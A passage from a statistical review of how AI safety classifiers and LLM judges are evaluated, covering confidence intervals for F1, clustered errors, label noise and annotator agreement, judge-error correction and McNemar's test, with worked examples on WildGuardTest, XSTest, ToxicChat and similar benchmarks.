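The bootstrap has the same weakness as the usual interval on small sets. If a classifier makes no mistakes, every resample also has an F1 of 100 and the interval has no width. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than they should. They suggest a Bayesian alternative that takes only a few lines of code. It adds one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix, draws thousands of plausible sets of four proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as its parameters, calculates F1 for each set, and keeps the middle 95%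 of the F1 values. Readers can do this from a published confusion matrix, without the individual predictions.

### Five errors on XSTest-Resp

On XSTest-Resp, a set of 446 responses, WildGuard has an F1 of 94.7 for response harm and GPT-4 has 91.3. How precisely this 3.4-point gap is measured depends on how many of the responses are harmful, which Rao and colleagues give as 368 in their main text and 78 in their appendix.

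Two further details make it almost certain that the appendix is right. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a newer classifier, lists the set as 17.5% unsafe, which is 78 responses. Rao and colleagues' refusal labels also mark only 271 responses as complying with the user's request, so if 368 responses were harmful, nearly 100 refusals would have to be harmful too.

With 78 harmful responses, very few combinations of errors produce the published scores. WildGuard must have made 8 errors (6 misses and 2 false alarms, or 7 and 1), and GPT-4 made 13 or 14. The 3.4-point gap between them therefore comes from a difference of five or six errors. WildGuard's interval runs from about 90 to 97 and GPT-4's from about 85 to 95.

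If the class sizes were swapped, the same two F1 scores would correspond to 37 to 41 errors for WildGuard and 59 to 70 for GPT-4, a difference of at least 18 responses. WildGuard's interval would be less than two points either way. A reader who took the class sizes from the main text would therefore be much more confident in the result than the data justify.

### Prompts that resemble each other

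The intervals so far treat every example as an independent draw. But test builders often write many prompts from one template, rephrase the same request, or collect several replies to one prompt. A classifier that misses one version will probably miss others, so a researcher learns less from ten versions of a request than from ten unrelated requests.

WildGuardTest probably has some of this overlap. Rao and colleagues produced harmful prompts by asking GPT-4 for three requests at a time on one narrow topic, then rewrote plain prompts as jailbreaks. They removed prompts with very similar wording, but that does not remove similarities in topic or jailbreak technique.

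The standard remedy is to group related examples into clusters and calculate a clustered standard error. Miller gives the formula as

√( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the usual standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different examples from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the formula gives a standard error larger than SE. If they are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero and the formula gives roughly SE.

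Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to the company's models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the usual 0.44. That is the same loss of precision as having a ninth as many independent questions. The clustered error was 1.9 times the usual one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.1 times on another reading test. None of these tests involves safety classifiers, so the effect of clustering on ToxicChat or WildGuardTest may be larger or smaller.

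Readers who lack the individual scores can use the design effect, as in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between examples in a cluster. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent examples. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

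Clustering can occasionally make the usual standard error too large rather than too small. Rao and colleagues' version of SafeRLHF has 1,000 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. A classifier that judges only the prompt would give both responses the same label, and so get exactly one of each pair right. This does happen in practice. An early version of Lenin and colleagues' classifier labelled both members of a safe–unsafe pair correctly only 13.9% of the time. Errors in such pairs offset each other, so overall accuracy would vary less than the usual standard error implies. The standard error for recall would be unaffected, since each prompt has only one unsafe response.

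*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that makes the adjustment easy. It includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, as well as Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses six paraphrases of each question and counts the 180 prompts as 30 independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues found, however, that with few clusters even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage.

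### Errors that more examples do not reduce

A later estimate of the understatement is of similar size but has a different cause. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. The corrected errors were therefore about two to three times as large. (Kaplan cites the same work for a range of 40% to 60%.)

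The correction mainly covers the choice of judge model. In the safety application, three judges rated 141 answers from chat models. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. Adding more answers does not reduce the variance from differences between the judges. In a second application, which used votes on pairs of chatbot answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs. With larger samples, they contained it even less often, because they narrowed around the result of one particular judge and prompt.

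This estimate does not apply to every table of classifier scores. People labelled most of the test sets discussed here, so no judge is involved, although the labels still contain errors. A closer parallel is Messing's third application, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. There, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for under 3%, so the usual interval missed much less. The estimate is more relevant when a judge labels the test set, and it may also be relevant to GPT-4's scores as a classifier, which depend on the instructions researchers gave it.

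### Showing that an error is rare

Operators often care about very low error rates. If a service receives a million harmless prompts a day, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks 1,000 of them each day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer must test the classifier on far more harmless prompts than most test sets contain.

Suppose a classifier flags none of n harmless prompts. If its actual false positive rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n (the rule of three). A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 prompts (2,995 by the exact calculation). If the classifier flags one prompt, the same limit requires about 4,740 prompts, and if it flags two, about 6,300.

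XSTest has 250 safe prompts. A classifier that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of 1.2% on similar prompts. In Rao and colleagues' jailbreak trial with Tulu 2, filtering with WildGuard led to one refusal in 250 harmless prompts, or 0.4%. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.01% to 2.2%, so WildGuard could block one harmless prompt in 50 or one in several thousand.

The rule also applies to missed attacks, and it is especially limiting for single categories of harm. WildGuardTest has 48 prompts about cyberattacks, so a classifier that caught all of them could still miss about 6% of such prompts. ToxicChat has enough harmless prompts to support a claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate, but only if the classifier flags almost none of them and the labels are nearly perfect, since a few toxic prompts mislabelled as harmless would invalidate the result.

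### Rates that no feasible test can rule out

Kaur extends this reasoning to ask which error rates a test of realistic size could rule out. The paper is about how often chat models produce harmful output, but the same calculation applies to a classifier's misses or false alarms.

The argument compares two possible values of the true error rate, an unacceptable p and an acceptable p/2. A clean result, with no errors in n trials, has probability (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which a clean result should multiply the odds that the rate is unacceptable. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, a clean result divides those odds by about 14. With p = 0.1%, it multiplies them by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass the 520-prompt test without an error 59% of the time.

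The number of prompts needed rises in proportion as the rate falls:

| Unacceptable rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. Kaur calculates that if releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and before testing the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, the test must cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify release.

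Kaur then assumes that no test can have more than 100,000 independent prompts. If the rate of concern is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on a test of that size would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such categories and rely on other kinds of evidence, but defends benchmarks for common harms. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, even one failure in 520 prompts favours the acceptable rate, though less strongly than a clean result does, because a true rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average.

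The mathematics is simple and, as Kaur says, dates from 1983. The conclusion depends more on the assumptions, such as the limit of 100,000 prompts. A developer who could generate and score a million independent prompts would lower the boundary tenfold. Sets that people label by hand have a much lower practical limit. With 5,000 prompts the boundary is about 0.03%, so rates of one in 10,000 are too low to test.

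Skilled attackers can also avoid the boundary, because the argument only covers prompts that rarely succeed. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and to measure them a team would need reference systems already known to be unsafe or safe. It would also have to count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends.

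Even a very large clean test only bounds the error rate on the kind of prompts it contains. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This does not show that the sets are poor samples of attacks, because ordinary queries are not attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

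## How far can the labels be trusted?

A confidence interval accounts for the choice of test examples, but it is calculated as if every gold label were correct. People often disagree about what is harmful, and a classifier that gives the right answer is marked wrong if the label is wrong. The same happens when a judge model replaces the human annotators and mislabels an example.

### How often annotators agree

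Two people who label prompts at random will still agree on some of them. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Cohen's version is for two annotators and Fleiss' version is for three or more, but both have the form

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of examples on which annotators agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

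Three annotators labelled each prompt–response pair in WildGuardTest. Rao and colleagues report kappas of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm, which they call moderate to substantial agreement. About 45% of the prompts are harmful, so two annotators would agree on about 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 means that they typically agreed on about 78%. Only 17% of the responses are harmful, so chance agreement is 72%, and a kappa of 0.50 corresponds to about 86% agreement. The annotators therefore agreed more often about response harm than about prompt harm, even though the kappa for response harm is lower.

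Cohen's kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, even if annotators usually agree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people agreed on 92.6% of 1,050 prompt–response pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.66 because few of the pairs were harmful. Randolph's kappa, which fixes chance agreement at 50% for two labels, was 0.85. Comparing test sets therefore requires knowing which statistic each one uses. For Aegis, *RSafe* (2025) cites 74% agreement among 12 annotators. If that is raw agreement, the comparable figure for WildGuardTest is its 78% agreement on prompts, which is slightly higher, rather than its kappa of 0.55.

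### From three opinions to one label

Rao and colleagues used the majority vote of the three annotators as the gold label. Voting works well against careless slips. If annotators made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 78% agreement would mean that each mislabelled about 13% of prompts and the majority only about 4.5%. But mistakes on hard prompts are unlikely to be independent. Two annotators can misjudge the same well-disguised request, which makes the gold label wrong.

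The team also removed items on which all three annotators gave different answers (harmful, harmless and unsure). This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where users will still send ambiguous prompts.

Finally, the team ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where its answer differed from the annotators' label. This can correct many mistakes, but only those that GPT-4 does not share. Suppose 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong and GPT-4 disagrees with 60 of them. The researchers fix those 60, but nobody inspects the other 20, where GPT-4 made the same mistake as the annotators. GPT-4's 20 wrong answers then count as correct, while a rival that judged all 20 correctly is marked wrong, which moves the comparison by four points in GPT-4's favour. The real effect on WildGuardTest may be much smaller, but WildGuard and GPT-4 are only 1.0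 point apart on its prompts.

WildGuard may benefit from the same check, because GPT-4 also helped label its training data. Rao and colleagues audited 500 of those items and found that GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority on 92% for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. They conclude that GPT-4's labels are high quality, but the response-harm figure only weakly supports this. If harmful responses were as rare in the audit as in WildGuardTest, a program that called every response harmless would have matched the majority on about 83%.

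### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of a, and a share e of the labels are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, the classifier's measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. With 8% wrong labels, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 87.8%, and one with a true accuracy of 93% scores about 86.1%. The better classifier still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, and a test needs about 1.4 times as many examples to detect it. A perfect classifier would score 92%. Any tool that scores well above that has probably made some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

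Label errors can lower F1 more than accuracy when harm is rare. If 2% of the labels were flipped at random in a test set with the same make-up as the full ToxicChat set (362 toxic prompts and 4,721 harmless ones), about 94 harmless prompts would be labeled toxic and about 7 toxic prompts would be labeled harmless. A perfect classifier would then have an accuracy of about 98% but an F1 of about 87.

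Systematic labeling errors can matter more, because they can change which classifier scores higher. In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, 80 have the wrong label. Classifier B makes more mistakes than A, but 40 of B's mistakes match the annotators' mistakes, so the test scores them as correct.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 50 | 70 |
| Mistakes shared with the labels | 0 | 40 |
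| Mistakes counted by the test | 130 | 70 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Measured accuracy | 87% | 93% |

Classifier B is 2 points worse but appears 6 points better. A similar error could occur when a team trains a classifier on labels made under the same guidelines, or by the same model, as its test labels. More test examples would not help, because the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong difference.

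### Studies that relabelled safety data

The 8% in these examples is hypothetical. To measure the real rate, researchers would have to draw examples at random from a test set and have careful annotators relabel them. In the available studies, researchers mostly rechecked examples they had reason to think were difficult or mislabeled.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that contains both WildGuard's training data and WildGuardTest. The new labels matched the old ones on only 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which hide or disguise what the user wants. The team chose difficult prompts, to which a set of trained classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so the result doesn't mean that 28% of WildGuardMix is mislabelled.

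The new labels are also uncertain. Only 225 of the prompts had more than one new annotator, and the kappa on these was 0.55. If about half of these prompts were harmful, that kappa means two new annotators agreed on about 78% of them. The new annotators disagreed with each other nearly as often as with the original labels, so the study is better evidence that these prompts are hard to label than that the original labels are wrong.

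In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) used their tool of the same name to look for mistakes in existing labels. The tool has language models argue about whether a response breaks a written policy and then gives a verdict. The team reports several cases, in HarmBench and other datasets, where the tool flagged responses that the team believes people had wrongly labelled safe. However, the team found these cases by examining labels that differed from the tool's verdicts, so correcting them would only raise the tool's agreement with the labels, and any mistakes it shared with the original annotators would remain.

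*GLiGuard* has the same weakness. Its developers inspected a subset of their classifier's apparent errors on five benchmarks and attribute a substantial share of them to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. They may well be right about some of these examples, but checking only apparent errors can't reveal cases where the classifier was credited for matching a wrong label.

### Mistakes and real disagreements

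Some labels are disputed because annotators follow different policies, not because anyone made a mistake. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a response explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, which has the label "safe" in the original dataset. They label it unsafe because their policy, from the industry group MLCommons, prohibits false information that could harm the public. Another annotator might reserve "unsafe" for help with crime or violence. Both labels could be correct under their own policies, so more careful annotation would not settle the disagreement.

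*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between disagreements that arise because annotators misunderstand the task, because the policy is ambiguous, and because people hold different values. To tell these apart, the team fitted a simple, readable model to each annotator's labels. The model shows which features of a conversation lead that person to call it unsafe. The team applied this method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations.

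The annotators' disagreements were of three kinds. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although their task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not say whether that was acceptable. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly before turning to Mount Everest, millennials called the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

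Most of the demographic groups had identifiable patterns of calling conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. A majority vote removes these differences from the gold label, so a classifier loses points when it agrees with a minority group against the majority. The fitted models only approximate how people decide, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that belonging to a group causes someone's judgments. *PluriHarms* (2026), which also treats disagreement about harm as real, points out that DICES does not systematically target cases likely to divide people. Differences on such cases could be larger.

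The remedy for disagreement over labels depends on its cause. Better instructions can fix misunderstandings, and a clearer policy can fix ambiguities. If people disagree about values, a single error rate for the labels has no clear meaning, so a test needs either to state whose policy it applies or to give separate scores for different groups.

Correct labels can also be wrong when they are reused for a different task. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the prompt's label matched one annotator's label for the whole exchange on only 61% of pairs, and the other annotator's on 57%. The labels can differ because a model may refuse a harmful prompt, which makes the exchange harmless. A researcher who reused the prompt labels to test a response classifier would therefore have wrong labels for around 40% of the pairs, even if every prompt was labeled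 correctly.

### When a model supplies the labels

Model judges can label thousands of responses, but someone still has to choose the policy they apply. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduces a multilingual classifier, used GPT-4o to produce two versions of the gold labels for two sets of prompts, one with the instructions for Llama Guard 3 and one with those for Aegis, because the instructions affect the labels. Different models' labels also differ. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and the labels from any two of them differed on 10% to 20% of the examples.

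*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of judges. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open chat models, using several attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and obtained the rest through Labelbox, a labelling service. They reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

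They compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier. On 2,746 responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack, the judges' average accuracy was a little above 50%. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold did not help much. They conclude that judges evaluating attacks perform only slightly better than a coin flip.

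They also corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, measured against the human ratings. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

The main problem with these results is that the researchers had people label only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Nearly all the other responses would have been refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to responses that StrongREJECT flagged, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that every judge gets right, and StrongREJECT flags the other 100. A judge that is right on 57 of those 100 would have an accuracy of 57% in this study and 95.7% on all the responses.

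Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients who test positive, they can't tell how many sick patients the test missed. For the same reason, the study can't estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed, and its corrected success rates can only be lower than the reported ones. Missed harm could matter even if it is rare. If StrongREJECT flags 500 of 10,000 responses and 110 of those are harmful, it would miss another 95 harmful responses if 1% of the other 9,500 were harmful.

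The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the number of labelled responses as both 6,642 and 6,442, and the judges' average accuracy as both 57% and 53%. More seriously, it lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. The correction lowers a reported success rate of 50% to 11% if precision is 22%, but only to 39% if precision is 78%.

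The study does support the narrower conclusion that when one judge has flagged a response to an attack, other judges are poor at telling whether the flag is right. This still matters because researchers usually count an attack as successful as soon as a judge flags one response.

Judges look much better in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual study of refusals. The study drew 185 responses to harmful requests at random, regardless of how any judge had labelled them. Two judges matched the final human labels of safe or unsafe on 178 and 177 of them, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.76. The published kappas imply that only 15 of the responses were unsafe. Each judge caught 14 of these but also flagged 6 or 7 safe responses, so about 30% of its flags were wrong despite an accuracy of 96%. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, but their results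 conflict less than they seem to, because a judge can label nearly all responses correctly even when many of its flags are wrong.

The random sample also allows only a rough estimate of missed harm. Catching 14 of 15 unsafe responses is compatible with a true recall from about 70% to 99%.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether a prompt could stop chat models from giving overconfident medical answers. Afrasyab avoided verification bias in a similar way, choosing 72 answers for one of the physician reviews by the type of case and prompt, without regard to the judges' labels. The main judge flagged all 6 answers that most of the physicians called unsafe, but it passed only 55% of the safe ones. The main result also depended on the judge. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points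 according to the main judge and by 13.1 according to another.

Human reviewers' labels need checking too. In another of Afrasyab's reviews, one physician called 87.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and gave nearly identical reasons for most of them. Afrasyab excluded those ratings.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct a harm rate based on its labels. They need its sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity (the share of harmless responses it passes). If the true harm rate is θ, the judge flags a share

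p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this formula to language models. Suppose a judge flags 10% of responses as harmful and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected harm rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would give 5.3%, because this method leaves out the harmful responses that the judge missed.

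The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the researchers measured specificity on 100 harmless responses and the judge passed 95 of them, the Wilson interval for specificity runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. At the lower end, false alarms alone would account for more than the 10% of responses flagged, so the corrected rate is zero. At the upper end, it is about 9%. This range does not include uncertainty in the sensitivity or in the 10%. An interval based only on the number of responses the judge labelled would leave out nearly all of this uncertainty.

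*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when the correction fails. The correction's effect depends on J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the harm rate is low, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1/J points. That is 1.2 points for the judge in the example (J = 0.85) and 1.8 for Afrasyab's main judge (J = 0.55). A judge with 57% accuracy on a balanced set is too weak to correct, because its J is only 0.14 and each point of error becomes about 7 points.

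The correction can also bias a comparison if researchers use the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, because a judge's behaviour can vary between models. Afrasyab's main judge labelled 54 percentage points more of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers unsafe than the other judge did, but only about 5 points more of Grok 4.3's. Using one average correction for both models would probably make Gemini look less safe than it is and Grok look safer than it is. Researchers need human labels for each model to compare them fairly.

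### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many judge labels with a few human ones. People label a random sample. Researchers then measure the average difference between the human and judge labels in that sample and add it to the judge's result for the whole set.

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and people label a random sample of 400 from the full 10,000. In this sample, the judge flagged 40 responses, 18 of them wrongly, and missed 2 harmful ones. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (2 − 18) / 400, or −4 points, so the corrected harm rate is 10% − 4%, or 6%. People found 24 harmful responses in the sample, which also gives 6%. Using the judge therefore doesn't change the estimate in this example, and this simple form of the correction barely narrows the interval, from ±2.3 points with human labels alone to ±2.2.

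A refinement called power tuning gives the judge less weight if its labels are noisy. The best weight here is about 0.54, and the interval shrinks to ±1.7 points. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge labels. With n human labels among N responses, the result is about as precise as one based on

n / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) )

human labels. In the example ρ² is about 0.47, so the 400 human labels are worth about 730.

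*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python library that applies this method to nine common statistical tests. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference, using judges with various biases, and counted how often each test found a difference anyway (a false positive). The corrected tests had a false positive rate of about 5%, as intended. The rate was far higher for tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agreed closely with people. In one simulation with a strongly biased judge and binary labels such as harmful or harmless, it was about 37% even though kappa was 0.81.

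A judge can agree closely with human labels and still bias a comparison between systems, because kappa does not show which system benefits from the judge's mistakes. If most of the mistakes favour one of two equally safe systems, their scores will differ, and with enough examples the difference becomes statistically significant. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting judge scores however high the agreement is. Researchers should also develop the judge on data separate from the human-labelled sample, because adjusting its instructions to fit that sample would make its errors look smaller than they are.

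The method needs human labels for a random sample of responses. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not correct a harm rate for all responses, because people saw only flagged ones. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it moves the judge's result towards the annotators' view of harm, including any mistakes they share.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system and accepts no fewer than 15. For rare harms, even 30 is too few. If 6% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 contains about two harmful ones on average, and 16% of such samples contain none. In those samples, a judge that passed every response would agree perfectly with the annotators, and the method would treat it as flawless. When agreement is perfect, Arawjo suggests adding two invented examples per system to the labelled sample, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.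 This keeps the interval from being too narrow, but it doesn't measure how often the judge misses real harm.

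## When does one classifier really beat another?

Checking whether two classifiers' confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do, is a poor way to compare their scores when both labelled the same examples. Some prompts are hard for every classifier, so a sample that happens to include many of them lowers both scores and changes the gap between them much less. The intervals can therefore overlap even when one classifier is clearly better.

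### Counting the disagreements

Suppose classifier A labels 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly and classifier B labels 880 correctly. The usual intervals, 88.1% to 91.9% and 86.0% to 90.0%, overlap. A 2×2 table shows how often the two were right on the same prompts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 870 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 960 prompts on which both were right or both were wrong. If A and B were equally accurate, each of the other 40 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10. With m disagreements, of which the less successful classifier wins k, the exact two-sided value is

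p = 2 × [ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k) ] / 2ᵐ

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, and any result above 1 counts as 1. Here p is 0.002. If A alone had been right on 110 prompts and B alone on 90, both scores and both intervals would be the same, but p would be 0.18.

The test normally requires each classifier's verdict on each prompt, but on SimpleSafetyTests the published scores are enough. GPT-4 missed none of the 100 prompts, so whenever another tool disagreed with it, GPT-4 was right. Aegis-Guard Permissive missed two prompts, which gives p = 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and Llama Guard 2 missed eight, which gives p = 0.008.

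A lead of five examples or fewer cannot be significant at the 5% level, however large the test set. Even if the leading classifier is right every time the two disagree, five disagreements give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031. GPT-4 leads WildGuard by five examples on HarmBench's prompts, so its lead is not significant. On XSTest-Resp, WildGuard made five or six fewer errors than GPT-4, and p lies between 0.03 and 0.38, depending on how many errors they shared.

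The same rule applies to *Safety Game*, in which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) tested a method for choosing the safest useful answer from several candidates. They call its result with one Llama model a clear gain, but on a set of 221 questions it scored 67.9% against 65.6% for the best rival, a difference of five questions.

The paper ran McNemar's test on a much larger set, SafetyBench, and reports p-values below 0.0001 for almost all comparisons, which it describes as decisive improvements. But the p-value doesn't show which method did better. With the smallest model, the paper's method scored 39.0% and the best rival scored 44.6%, so a tiny p-value there would be evidence that the paper's method is worse.

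*Semalith v1.4* (2026), a report on a small classifier, applies McNemar's test on 16 benchmarks, but only to compare the previous version of the classifier with Meta's PromptGuard 2. The report's title compares the new version with Llama Guard 3. The report uses summary tables for that comparison, explaining that Llama Guard 3 outputs labels instead of numerical scores. McNemar's test needs only labels, so the lack of scores doesn't rule it out.

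### How many examples a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Let d be the share of examples on which exactly one classifier is right, and δ the difference in accuracy. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the comparison, with a variance of about d, so the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n). To have 80% power at the 5% significance level, δ must be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

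n ≈ 7.85 · d / δ²

Two classifiers that each make mistakes on 10% of examples, and share half of those mistakes, have d = 10%. Detecting a two-point difference between them takes about 2,000 examples. The table gives the smallest accuracy difference that several test sets can detect with 80% power:

| Test set | Examples | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 359 | 3.3 points | 4.7 | 6.6 |
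| XSTest | 450 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| ToxicChat, full | 5,083 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Miller gives a more general version of the formula and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In the worked example behind that advice, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, but the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

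Many published leads are too small for these test sets to detect reliably. WildGuard leads GPT-4 by 1.0 point of F1 on WildGuardTest's prompts, where one point of F1 corresponds to roughly one point of accuracy. With d = 10%, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 7,850 examples. On 1,725 prompts, a real lead of that size would be significant only about a quarter of the time, and only when the measured lead was 1.5 points or more. Papers that highlight only significant leads will therefore tend to exaggerate them.

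On the same set of 1,725 prompts, the gap between LR-Guard and CoLaGuard is about eight to ten prompts. This gap could be statistically significant only if the two classifiers disagreed on no more than about 20 prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test to compare ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts, and describes that number as adequate for detecting meaningful differences. It is enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 percentage points if two classifiers disagree on 10% of the prompts, or 3.3 points if they disagree on 20%. Whether smaller differences are meaningful depends on how the classifier will be used.

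Chandrahas's evalci library does these calculations from a table with one row per example and model. It runs McNemar's test, using the exact form when two models disagree on fewer than 25 examples, and estimates statistical power. In a demonstration, Chandrahas compared nine language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, three gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models' individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores as if they came from separate samples. A paired test might have found some of these three gaps significant.

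### Testing a difference in F1

McNemar's test compares accuracy, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different F1 scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. Classifier A catches 80 of them and raises 40 false alarms, while B catches 50 and raises 10. Both make 60 mistakes, so McNemar's test finds no difference, but A has an F1 of 72.7 and B has 62.5. Running the test separately on the harmful and the harmless prompts would show the differences in recall and false positive rate.

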